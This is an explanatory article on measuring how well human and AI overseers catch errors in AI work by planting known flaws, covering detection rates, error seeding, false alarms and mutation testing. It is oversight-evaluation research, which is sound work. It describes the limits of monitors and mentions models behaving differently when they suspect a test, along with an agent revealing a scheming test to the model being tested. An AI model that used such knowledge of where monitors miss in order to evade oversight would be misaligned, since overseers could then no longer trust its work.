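# Planting known flaws in AI work to measure how many an overseer catches

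## What planting flaws is meant to measure

Planting flaws measures how well a reviewer catches errors. A researcher deliberately puts an error into a piece of work, such as a proof, program, data analysis or argument, records it, and passes the work to whoever would normally check it. The result is the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches. The method developed in software testing, and other fields use versions of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two examples. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

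The method interests AI researchers because AI systems now produce a great deal of work that nobody can grade. The *overseer* is whoever or whatever checks this work, which may be a person, an AI model, or both together. When an overseer approves an AI agent's analysis, someone with the correct answer could check whether the approval was right, but they would hardly have needed the analysis. Nobody can tell from the approvals alone, since an overseer who passes 95 analyses out of 100 may be reading good work carefully or bad work carelessly.

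In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the tasks where this problem is worst: those without clear evaluation criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on these tasks, and that training an AI system to win approval makes the problem worse because the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers overlook.

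The volume of transcripts adds to the difficulty. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, review about 50 transcripts of internal AI agent activity a week, which is less than 0.01% of the total. AI monitors review most of the rest. Apollo has planted failures in agent transcripts to measure what two such monitors miss, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. We know of no comparable public test of the people who receive the monitors' output.

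### Other ways to check the checker

The usual test of an overseer uses questions whose answers experts know. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a "sandwiching" design, in which non-experts work with a model more capable than they are, and experts grade the outcome only at the end of each round. This works as long as someone is more capable than the model. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes experts specialising ever more narrowly as tasks get harder, until no one person can supply the right answer to a question that crosses fields, though a specialist may still be able to rule out a wrong one.

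Another option is to wait for real defects to surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies log the defects in AI-generated code and analyses, and record whether each was found during review, after review, or once the work was already in use. Using real defects is a large advantage, but the log includes only those that somebody has found. The defects that nobody ever finds are the most worrying, and they never count against the overseer.

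### One known fact about an ungraded piece of work

A made-up example shows what planting flaws adds. An AI agent has data on 200 cancer patients, including 5,000 gene measurements for each and whether the patient responded to a drug. Half of them did. The agent sets aside 50 patients as held-out data, which it doesn't use to build the model, so that they can provide a fair test. Among the other 150 patients, it picks the 20 measurements that best separate responders from non-responders. It fits a model to those 20 measurements, tests it on the held-out patients, and reports 68% accuracy.

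Nobody knows whether this analysis is sound. The responders' samples may have gone through a different machine, or some patients may appear twice. A researcher now plants a flaw by swapping two steps, so that the agent picks its 20 measurements using all 200 patients and sets the 50 test patients aside afterwards. This leaks information from the test data into the model. With 5,000 measurements to choose from, some will line up with the drug response by chance, and the altered procedure favours those that also line up in the test patients. The reported accuracy rises to, say, 84%, but it is now a much less reliable estimate of how well the model would do on new patients.

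The researcher still cannot grade the analysis as a whole, but now knows that it contains this leak. An overseer who approves the altered version has missed something, whether or not the original deserved approval. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, calls the same technique "tampers" in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The analysis before the change is the *base work*. The leak is a *planted flaw*, an error that someone added on purpose, recording its location and nature. If the different machines or the duplicate patients turn out to be real problems, they are *natural flaws*, errors that arose while the agent was producing the work.

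Planted flaws look different in other kinds of work. In a proof, the flaw might be a line that divides both sides by *x* − *y* when *x* could equal *y*. In code, it might be an "or" in place of an "and" in the condition that decides who may delete a file. In an argument, it might be a step from "the drug lowers blood pressure" to "the drug prevents strokes" with no evidence connecting them.

The overseer can be a set of automated tests rather than a reader, as in the project described in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026). "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the project's operator explained. Checking a test meant deliberately recreating a particular failure it was meant to catch and confirming that the test failed.

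### How a test runs

A test starts with choosing base work, which should resemble the work the overseer will review in practice. It can have some flaws of its own. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) plants flaws in experiment designs reconstructed from published machine learning papers, and requires only that the altered design be less sound than the original in the respect that was edited. But if the base work is badly broken, an overseer who stops at the first fatal error may never reach the planted one, and the test will count that as a miss.

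The researcher then plants the flaw, ideally with a small edit, because a change in style or length could reveal it. The median edit by Ebadian and colleagues changed 2.0% of the text, in designs about 1,050 words long. The rest of the work also has to stay consistent with the edit. If the researcher swaps the two steps in the written description but leaves the old order in the attached code, the overseer may notice the mismatch without thinking about the leak.

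The record of each planted flaw should state what was there before, what replaced it, and why the change does harm. It can include exact figures. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a blinded test with flaws planted in models that predict patient outcomes, lists how many predictions each flaw changed and by how much. In one model, the researchers reversed the effect of age on the risk of death, which changed the prediction for 96% of the training patients by an average of 1.15 in log-odds (a logarithmic scale for probabilities).

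Someone also has to check that the planted flaw really is a flaw. For the leak, they can shuffle the drug responses among the patients at random, so that there is nothing left to predict, and run both versions again. The original should now score about 50% on the held-out patients, and the leaky version will score well above that.

Most flaws offer no such test, so their validity is a matter of judgement. Ebadian and colleagues had AI models confirm that each edit changed the experiment someone would actually run, that a reader could detect the flaw from the text alone, and that no odd wording made the altered design identifiable. People with graduate-level training in machine learning then reviewed a sample. The researchers estimate from these reviews that 86% of the items are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). For most of the items that failed, the reviewer agreed that the method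 had changed but not that it had clearly become worse. If 14 in every 100 planted "flaws" are defensible choices, an overseer who catches every real flaw and rightly lets the others pass will score 86%.

Next the researcher mixes altered pieces with unaltered ones and gives them to the overseer without saying which are which. The unaltered pieces are needed because an overseer could otherwise score 100% by objecting to everything. Ideally the overseer also doesn't know there is a test, since an overseer who expects a planted error may look harder for one. Pistillo and colleagues caution that tests with planted flaws plausibly overstate detection in real work, because both human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

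*Tampered ML* provides some direct evidence of this. Ebadian and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 896 pairs of designs, each of which at least one of three strong models had failed on. Both models became better at telling the designs apart when they were told that one design in the pair contained a deliberate flaw, a hint that an overseer at work doesn't get.

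The last step is scoring, where it is easy to give the overseer too much credit. Suppose the overseer rejects the altered cancer analysis because 200 patients are too few for 5,000 measurements. The verdict is right and the complaint may be fair, but this should not count as a catch because the overseer missed the leak.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of correct and flawed solutions with expert notes on the errors, uses two scores. One records whether the overseer correctly judged whether the solution was right, and the other records whether it identified the error the expert had noted. The paper separates them because an overseer that rejects bad work for the wrong reason may be relying on a rule of thumb that will fail on harder problems.

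The strictest grade in *Tampered ML* asks for still more: the same element of the design, the same change to it, and the same account of why the change does harm. For the leak, the overseer would have to point to the selection of the measurements, observe that it used the held-out patients, and explain that this inflates the accuracy. Ebadian and colleagues applied this standard to 8,781 judgements in which a model had picked the sound design when it saw the pair in one order and the flawed design when it saw the other. They looked only at the reasoning behind the correct pick. It matched the planted flaw exactly in 85.5% of cases, and nearly all the rest pointed to the right element for a different reason. (Another AI model did this grading, though two further models mostly agreed with it on a sample.)

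### From counts to rates

Suppose the researcher runs the test on 80 analyses like the cancer one, planting a leak in 40 and leaving the other 40 alone. The overseer rejects 34 of the altered analyses and names the leak in 26. The *detection rate* is the share of flaws of a stated kind that the overseer identifies, which is 26 out of 40, or 65%. Counting rejections alone would give 85%. The detection rate applies only to leaks of this sort, not to other flaws such as a badly chosen baseline.

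A *false alarm* is a report of a flaw where there is none. In two of the unaltered analyses, the overseer claims that the agent selected its measurements using all the patients. The researcher has checked the order of the steps and knows this is wrong, so these are false alarms. In 15 others, the overseer reports something else, perhaps duplicate patients. These reports may be false alarms or correct discoveries of natural flaws, so counting all 15 against the overseer could penalize it for finding real flaws. Planting flaws therefore measures misses far better than it measures false alarms.

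*Prevalence* is the share of reviewed pieces that contain a flaw. The researcher set the prevalence of planted leaks in the test at one half. In ordinary work nobody knows the prevalence, and the number of flaws an overseer misses depends on it. An overseer who misses 35% of leaks will miss 7 leaks per 1,000 analyses if 2% of the analyses contain one, and 140 if 40% do. For this reason, Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating their accuracy figures as estimates of harm in real use.

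The 65% figure also describes only leaks that a researcher planted. People who rely on the overseer care about the errors that the AI agent makes unprompted, which may be easier or harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these to look unlike any human mistake. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model being tested. A researcher choosing flaws to plant might never think of that one. If training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice, the remaining flaws will be harder to find than the planted ones, and the measured rate will overstate how many the overseer catches.

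Planting flaws can also make the estimated catch rate too low. Ebadian and colleagues discarded the pairs that were easy for a panel of models, and an overseer might well do better on everyday errors than on flaws that passed this filter. An overseer that catches 65% of planted leaks may therefore catch a very different share of natural ones.

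## What a detection rate on planted flaws can and cannot show

If an overseer catches planted and natural flaws equally often, we can also use the detection rate, together with the number of natural flaws the overseer found during the test, to estimate how many natural flaws are still in the work.

The idea comes from a method biologists use to count animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they catch some, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the tagged fish turn up in a later catch, that catch probably holds about a fifth of all the fish. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with applying the method to computer programs. Mills suggested adding known errors to a program and counting how many a programmer finds while debugging it, without knowing which errors were added.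 Software engineers call this *error seeding*.

The formula takes one step to derive. If the overseer is equally likely to catch either kind of flaw, the share of natural flaws caught should be about the same as the share of planted flaws caught. So:

natural flaws in total ≈ confirmed natural flaws found ÷ detection rate on planted flaws

Suppose a researcher plants 50 flaws in a batch of analyses and the overseer catches 35, a detection rate of 70%. The overseer also reports 28 natural flaws, all of which the researcher confirms. Dividing 28 by 0.7 gives an estimated total of 40 natural flaws, so the overseer missed about 12. In *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, Cameron (2013) gives students the same calculation with 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones found, which gives 300 real faults. Cameron's count of the remaining faults includes the 27 planted ones that nobody found,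 which also have to be removed.

These estimates are imprecise even when the assumptions hold. The 95% confidence interval for 35 out of 50 runs from about 55% to 82%, which puts the total between 34 and 51 natural flaws and the number missed between 6 and 23. These ranges ignore chance variation in the 28 natural flaws found. Small counts make the estimates much less precise. In one example in the 1977 report, the program contains 25 marked errors and a programmer finds 25 errors, of which 4 are marked. The estimate is 156 errors in all, with a 90% interval from 88 to 328.

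### What the estimate assumes

The estimate of missed flaws depends mostly on the assumption that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to detect. With the same test results, the overseer in the first example could be catching only 40% of natural flaws. The 28 confirmed flaws would then imply a total of 70, of which the overseer missed 42 instead of 12.

Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999) simulated what happens when an analyst wrongly assumes that natural and planted faults are found at the same rate. The simulated program had 400 natural faults, which were found at half the rate of the planted ones. When testing stopped after half the planted faults had been found, the analyst's estimate averaged 238 natural faults. Only 2% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number, because the intervals account for sampling error but not for a wrong assumption. When testing continued until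 90% of the planted faults had been found, the average estimate rose to 304. A longer search finds more of the hard faults, but a reviewer who reads an analysis only once doesn't get that benefit.

Yip and colleagues also tried to estimate the ratio between the two rates from the test itself. When testing stopped once half the planted faults had been found, the method gave no estimate in about 44% of simulations. They recommend either getting the ratio from an outside source, which in practice means comparing planted and natural flaws directly, or making the planted faults as similar to real ones as possible.

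The estimate of natural flaws can be too low or too high. According to the 1977 report, if some errors are harder for everyone to find, the estimate will mostly cover the easier ones and come out too low. But two people with different techniques may be "fishing in different waters". If a researcher plants flaws in the statistics while the overseer mostly reads the data handling, for example, the overseer will catch few of the planted flaws and the estimate will be too high.

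Independence matters as well: finding one flaw should not change the chance of finding another. An overseer who meets the planted leak, rejects the analysis and reads no further will report fewer natural flaws than usual. The researcher then divides too small a number by the detection rate and concludes that the work was cleaner than it is. A conspicuous planted error could have the opposite effect by making the overseer suspicious of everything around it. (The experiment in *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* put three assumptions behind error seeding to the test on 17 Pascal programs.)

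### When nobody can confirm a reported flaw

The 28 natural flaws counted because the researcher could confirm them. Researchers can often do this, even for flaws that are hard to find. Spotting that some of 200 patients appear twice may be hard, but checking it takes a minute once someone has pointed it out. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI checker on published AI papers, relies on this. People reviewed the mistakes the checker reported in a sample of 60 papers, and a separate test with 90 planted mistakes measured how many it missed.

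Other complaints are much harder to settle, such as an objection that a baseline is unfair or that a questionnaire doesn't measure what it claims to. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and its reviews contained 512 comments. Nobody has checked how many of the other comments are right, so Litvak can't divide that number by 0.71 to estimate how many natural errors the papers contain. The results do show how often each system misses planted errors and how the systems compare.

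Epidemiologists have a correction for imperfect diagnostic tests that seems to offer a way out, because it doesn't require anyone to confirm individual reports. Let *d* be the share of flawed pieces that the overseer objects to, *f* the share of sound pieces that the overseer objects to, and *π* the prevalence of flaws. The share of all pieces that draw an objection is then

*p* = *dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*), so *π* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*).

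*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to AI models that grade other models' answers. If an overseer with *d* = 70% and *f* = 10% objects to 22% of analyses, the estimated prevalence is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. But *d* is measured on planted flaws, and if the overseer catches only 40% of natural flaws, the prevalence is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%.

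The formula is least reliable for weak overseers. When *d* is close to *f*, it divides by a number near zero, which magnifies any error in the two rates, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows. The formula can also give a negative prevalence if the overseer objects to a smaller share of pieces than the false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero.

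*f* is an even bigger problem for work that nobody can grade. A researcher can't measure it on the unaltered pieces in the test, because those are ordinary pieces of work, some of them flawed, and the share that draws an objection is *p*. Using *p* in place of *f* makes the estimated prevalence zero every time. Measuring *f* requires pieces known to be sound, and if people could routinely establish that, they wouldn't need the estimate.

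### How the mix of flaw types moves the rate

A detection rate is an average over whatever flaws the researcher chose to plant. Imagine an overseer who catches 90% of slips, such as a wrong sign, and 30% of missing assumptions. If 80% of the planted flaws are slips and the rest are missing assumptions, the detection rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If only 30% of natural flaws are slips, the same overseer catches 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48% of natural flaws. The rate on planted flaws is 30 points too high, even though planted and natural flaws *of the same type* are equally easy to find in this example.

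In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 11 of 27 defects (41%) planted in clinical manuscripts and their supporting files. It caught 5 of the 6 defects in the naming of reporting frameworks, but only 1 of the 9 breaches of style conventions, which made up a third of the test. Giving each of the seven classes of defect equal weight would raise the score to 57% without any change in the reviewer.

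The remedy is to measure the detection rate for each type of flaw separately and weight it by that type's share of natural flaws. Those shares are hard to find, because the natural flaws that the overseer has already found overrepresent the types it is better at catching. Out of 100 natural flaws in the example, the overseer catches 27 slips and 21 missing assumptions. Slips therefore look like 56% of the total when they are really 30%, and weighting by the shares among caught flaws gives a rate of 64% instead of 48%. A company's log of known defects would skew the weights in the same way.

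Dividing each count by its detection rate corrects this, giving 27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 slips and 21 ÷ 0.3 = 70 missing assumptions. Litvak proposes the same correction for scientific papers, so if reviewers catch only 10% of some type of error, we assume there are ten times as many as they found. Litvak says this probably won't work yet, because seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and for a type of error that nobody catches, the correction means dividing zero by zero.

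The same difficulty appears in the 1977 report. In its example, a program has 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium and 200 hard. The programmer finds enough easy and medium errors to estimate both groups correctly, but no hard ones. If someone already knows that easy errors make up 60% of the total, 1,200 ÷ 0.6 gives the correct total of 2,000. Without that knowledge, the hard errors can't be estimated, and these are presumably the ones people most want to know about.

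Flaws of the same type can also differ in how easy they are to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) varied the severity of the errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers, and for most systems and error types the detection rate rose from the subtlest errors to the most blatant. A researcher who plants the right proportion of mathematical errors but makes them too blatant will still overestimate the share of flaws the overseer catches.

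For software, Offutt and Hayes (1995), in *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*, suggest a way to check whether planted faults are realistic. They define the "semantic size" of a fault as the share of possible inputs on which the program goes wrong. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign barely changes the text but may make every output wrong, while writing ">" for "≥" may matter only when two values are equal. They would call a set of planted faults realistic if its semantic sizes are distributed like those of real faults. This is a sensible standard, but Offutt and Hayes had little data on the sizes of real faults, and again, people can measure only the real faults that somebody has found. A proof or an argument has no inputs to run, so the nearest equivalent might be the share of independent reviewers who notice the flaw.

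### Small samples

An overseer who catches all 50 planted flaws in a test could still miss about 6% of similar flaws. With a true miss rate of 5.8%, the overseer would have a one in twenty chance of catching all 50. When the overseer misses none, a common shortcut called the "rule of three" estimates the 95% upper limit on the miss rate by dividing 3 by the number of planted flaws. Lowering this limit to 1% requires catching all of about 300 planted flaws, and someone has to create and check each one.

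Running the overseer several times on the same flaws is easier than planting new ones, but each extra run adds much less information than a new flaw would. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four ways of reviewing code on eight cases, running each method three times per case. One method caught the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If each method's 24 runs were independent, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.017). But all three runs gave the same result in 21 of the 32 combinations of method and case, so the extra runs mostly repeated the first. Treating the eight cases as the units raises the p-value to 0.0625, and Kwon withdrew the claim of a difference. Kwon estimates that settling the question would take 12 to 25 cases.

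The same problem affects a perfect score. If an overseer catches all eight planted flaws in each of three runs, the upper limit on its miss rate is 12% when the runs are independent. When the three runs on each flaw always agree, there are effectively only eight trials, and the limit is 31%.

Planting several flaws in one document causes a similar problem, because a badly written paper may make all of them hard to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* therefore calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers. On the astrophysics papers, the two best systems caught 82.2% and 72.7% of the errors it classes as general issues, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Breaking results down by type of flaw makes the samples smaller still, so the rates for each type, which reweighting requires, are the least certain.

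### False alarms when flaws are rare

Tests usually contain far more flawed work than an overseer would normally see, and this makes the overseer's alarms look more trustworthy than they are. Take an overseer who catches 90% of flawed pieces and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. In a test of 1,000 pieces where half are flawed, there are 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of alarms are right. In ordinary work where 2% are flawed, the same overseer raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. About 16% of alarms are now right, though the overseer has not changed. (People may also search less carefully when flaws are rare, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

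For half the alarms to be right at 2% prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. Few tests could measure a rate that low. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which planted faults in the evidence behind research claims, AI judges raised no false alarms on 19 sound controls, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 15%. At 2% prevalence, a judge with that false-alarm rate and the roughly 60% detection rate the AI judges achieved would be right in fewer than one in ten alarms.

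False alarms can also inflate the detection rate, because the overseer might have flagged an altered piece even without the planted flaw. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right*, audited a system that withholds database answers it scores as doubtful. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. The system withheld 75% of answers with one kind, a wrong aggregate (a sum in place of an average, for example), but it had withheld 38% of the same answers before they were altered. The planted error caused it to withhold 26 (70%) of the 37 answers it had not withheld before. Across all eight kinds of planted error, the share withheld ranged from 70% to 100%, compared with 43.7% for answers that the AI model had got wrong by itself.

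A stricter rule for counting catches deals with most of this. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, each AI judge sees a step with a planted defect and, separately, the same step without it. The judge gets credit only if it flags the defective step and not the clean one. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) goes further by comparing each clean research proposal with a "sham" edit, which rewrites the same passage without making it worse. A judge that prefers the original over the sham as often as over the flawed version is reacting to signs of editing. The judge in that study called every sham comparison a tie, so its preferences between originals and flawed versions probably reflected the flaws.

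### What a planter can plant

A detection rate on planted flaws covers only flaws that the planter could think of and confirm were flaws. A stronger AI system may make errors that the planter would never think of, or would not recognise as errors, and the test can't include those.

Venkat and Anjali describe an error that shows how little strangeness this takes. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the rows whose location column names that state and answers 2, when the true answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago and now records the state in the first part of each site's identifier. The query is reasonable and the arithmetic is correct. A planter who doesn't know about the change in record-keeping can't plant this error, and wouldn't recognise it in the system's work either. (The example is illustrative,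 though Venkat and Anjali say it follows the pattern of cases met in practice.)

A researcher could have a stronger model plant the flaws, which would widen the range of ideas. But someone would still have to verify the results, and that person would be judging work that may be too hard to grade.

One reply is that some flaws can be planted in a way that guarantees they are errors. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) deals with databases of measurements collected from scientific papers, where nobody knows which values are wrong. It generates an artificial literature and corrupts some of the values, so that every error is known. The same approach could work for a proof that a computer can check. A program would change one step at random, the proof checker would reject the result, and the overseer would receive a version in ordinary mathematical prose. Nobody would need to have thought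 of that error, or even to understand the proof.

In *From Prose to Properties*, a program found all 553 planted faults, while AI judges with the same evidence found 61.8%, or 57.7% with a calculator. In many of the misses, the judge objected to a different comparison that also failed, so these figures understate how often the judges noticed a problem. The labels are about as reliable as labels can be, and the test shows a real weakness in the judges. But judges are unnecessary for faults of this kind, because a program can find them all, and an overseer matters most where no such program exists.

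Constructing flaws is more useful when the planter knows something the overseer doesn't, usually what the work said before the change. *EngTrace* has 60 planted defects that misstate a rule or formula without changing any digit. None of its automatic checks flagged any of them, and its four AI judges labelled at most about a third as errors. The planters could be confident about these defects because they started from correct answers, so a planter can certify flaws that are considerably harder to find than to make.

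Constructing flaws by altering an AI system's work can't establish that they resemble the ones the system makes by itself. Each change takes work that was sound at that point and makes one step worse. When an agent misunderstands the question at the outset, there is no sound version to alter, and its error may run through every line. Construction helps to confirm that the flaws are real and, when the changes are random, helps somewhat in coming up with them. It doesn't show how often such flaws occur naturally or whether natural ones are harder to see.

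The comparison with the original also means that the base work need not be perfect, as with the published experiments that Ebadian and colleagues altered. Judging that one version is worse on a single point is much easier than grading the whole design, so researchers can plant flaws even in work that nobody can grade. This method can still go wrong if the planted flaw interacts with an existing one. For example, if an agent has mistakenly coded the responders as non-responders, reversing the coding to plant a flaw will instead repair the analysis, and an overseer who correctly finds no fault with the coding will be scored as having missed a flaw.

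### Ranking overseers, estimating a level and bounding the worst case

How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Ranking two overseers requires the least, because an error that raises both scores equally leaves the order alone. Even so, the mix of flaws can reverse it. Suppose overseer A is the one from the earlier example, and overseer B is worse at slips but better at missing assumptions:

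| | Slips caught | Missing assumptions caught | Planted mix (80% slips) | Natural mix (30% slips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| Overseer B | 70% | 60% | 68% | 63% |

One overseer can score higher on the planted flaws while another catches more of the flaws that matter. This can happen only if each is better than the other on some type of flaw, so a researcher should compare their rates type by type before ranking them. Real overseers do have different strengths. Litvak found that Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, was among the best at catching statistical errors and among the weakest at catching problems of causal inference. The difficulty of the flaws also matters. Offutt and Hayes note that very easy or very hard planted faults hide differences between testing methods, because every method finds nearly all of them or hardly any.

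Ranking the AI systems that produce the work is riskier than ranking overseers. Suppose the overseer finds 28 confirmed flaws in each of two systems' work. Applying a 70% detection rate to both gives an estimate of 40 flaws each. But if one system's flaws are subtler and the overseer catches only 40% of them, that system made 70. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes the same problem for AI judges, where applying one correction to several models can bias the comparison between them.

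Estimating a level, such as "this overseer catches 70% of natural flaws", requires valid labels, realistic difficulty within each type, and the natural mix of types. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a software engineering textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" and advises against putting much confidence in the estimates, though it allows that one with known weaknesses is better than a guess. Reporting a range would often be more honest. For overseer A, the rates by type establish only that the overall rate is between 30% and 90%, depending on the mix. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the mix.

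A worst-case bound is the most demanding of the three. The claim that an overseer misses no more than 10% of serious flaws has to hold for any mix of flaws, including one made up entirely of the type the overseer handles worst. That mix is a real possibility if training on human approval has removed the errors that reviewers notice. The textbook's advice for avoiding assumptions about frequency is to aim for catching 100% of the planted faults, since a perfect score on every type stays perfect under any weighting. But a perfect score doesn't cover subtler flaws of the same types, or types that nobody planted, and planting more flaws from the same source won't change that.

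Drawing conclusions from misses requires far fewer assumptions. One of the seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test was the removal of a psychology paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. This shows that all of these systems can miss such an omission, regardless of how often it occurs in real papers.

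## Seeded errors and mutants in software testing

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the early 1970s, and they later collected hundreds of real faults to compare with the planted ones.

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg proposed planting errors in programs. He borrowed the idea from SAGE, an American air defence system whose operators watched radar screens for eight hours at a time, waiting for very rare events such as an unidentified aircraft. Tests had shown that operators stayed alert only if artificial events appeared now and then. Because the system generated these events itself, it could also measure each operator's performance. Weinberg wanted a similar system for programmers that would put random errors into a program and keep a hidden record of them. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would give an estimate of the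 rate at which he was removing the unknown ones.

Weinberg was mainly interested in motivation. Programmers tend to be overconfident about their own code, and it helps them to know that the program definitely contains errors and that someone else put them there. He admitted that nobody could simulate a bug as well as a radar system simulates an aircraft. The difference matters because a planted bug is somebody's guess at what real bugs are like, while an artificial blip can look just like a real one, so an operator who misses it would probably miss a real aircraft too.

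In 1972, Mills, who worked at IBM, used seeding to estimate how many errors remained in a program. The estimate is reliable only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Knight and Ammann (1985) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. They took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one seeded error each, an average of 24 per program. They measured an error's difficulty by its mean time to failure, which is how long the program runs on average before it goes wrong. An error triggered only by a rare combination of inputs has a much longer time to failure than one that spoils every output.

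A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, gives the outcome for three assumptions:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Seeded and natural errors are about equally hard to find | Supported: both kinds could be arbitrarily hard |
| Errors of the same type are equally hard to find | Not supported |
| Errors don't interfere with one another | False: a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one |

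The support for equal difficulty is thin. Two sets of errors can both range from obvious to nearly invisible and still differ a lot in average difficulty, and Mills's estimate needs the averages to match. The assumption about types failed, so reweighting detection rates by type of flaw will still leave a lot of variation within each type. The interference result is the most surprising, since it showed that a planted flaw can repair the work, even in an ordinary program. Knight and Ammann still thought that seeding could be useful if the statistical model took these results into account.

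### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing also plants errors in programs, but it does so to evaluate a *test suite*, the automated tests that developers run to check their code. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward introduced it in a 1978 article. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change. Each copy is a *mutant*, and the rule that produced the change is a *mutation operator*. Typical operators swap one comparison for another, replace a constant, or delete a statement.

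The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the suite has *killed* the mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

Here is a small Python function that returns the largest number in a list of integers:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
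            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose the suite has a single test, which checks that `largest([1, 3, 2])` returns 3. The table shows what happens to four mutants under this test and under a second test, which checks that `largest([5])` returns 5.

| Change | Result for `[1, 3, 2]` | Result for `[5]` |
|---|---|---|
| `x > best` becomes `x < best` | 1 (killed) | 5 |
| `best = x` becomes `pass`, which does nothing | 1 (killed) | 5 |
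| `xs[0]` becomes `xs[1]` | 3 | crash (killed) |
| `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | 3 | 5 |

The original test kills two of the four mutants, for a score of 50%. The mutant that starts from `xs[1]` survives because the loop goes through the whole list anyway, so the starting value matters only when the list has one element. The second test kills it. In practice, developers use surviving mutants like this one to find missing tests.

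No test can kill the last mutant. When `x` equals `best`, replacing one with the other changes nothing, so the mutant returns the same answer as the original function for every list. This is called an *equivalent mutant*, and it isn't a fault. Excluding it raises the original score from 50% to 67%, and the score with both tests to 100%.

Equivalent mutants are a serious problem because no general procedure can identify all of them. Someone has to examine the surviving mutants or accept an approximation. A common approximation treats a mutant as equivalent if thousands of tests fail to kill it, but this also discards the mutants that are hardest to kill.

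Mutants can also be too easy to catch. *Fault-Based Testing* calls a mutant useful only if it behaves differently from the original program on a small subset of the test cases. Catching a mutant that fails every test doesn't show whether the tests are thorough.

The textbook also shows by accident that a mutation score, which is based on comparing mutants with the original program, doesn't measure whether the original is correct. Its example program converts line endings between the conventions of different operating systems, and one of the mutants deletes a statement that resets a flag. A file that mixes two kinds of line ending should have killed this mutant, but the mutant and the original gave the same output because the original was wrong as well. One of the textbook's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

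### Why small changes might be enough

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave two reasons to think that small changes, such as a swapped symbol, would be enough to judge a set of tests, even though real faults are often more complicated.

The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that programmers write nearly correct programs. If so, many real faults will be small departures from a correct program, much like mutants. The *coupling effect* is the further hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch the complex ones.

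*Fault-Based Testing* argues for the coupling effect by treating a complex fault as several small changes made together. A test that exposes one of those changes will also expose the combination, unless the other changes cancel its effect. The early experiments supported this, but they built their complex faults by combining mutants. A programmer who chooses the wrong algorithm hasn't made a series of small slips, even if someone could describe the difference that way afterwards.

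Whether real faults are coupled to mutants is therefore an empirical question.

### Comparing mutants with real faults

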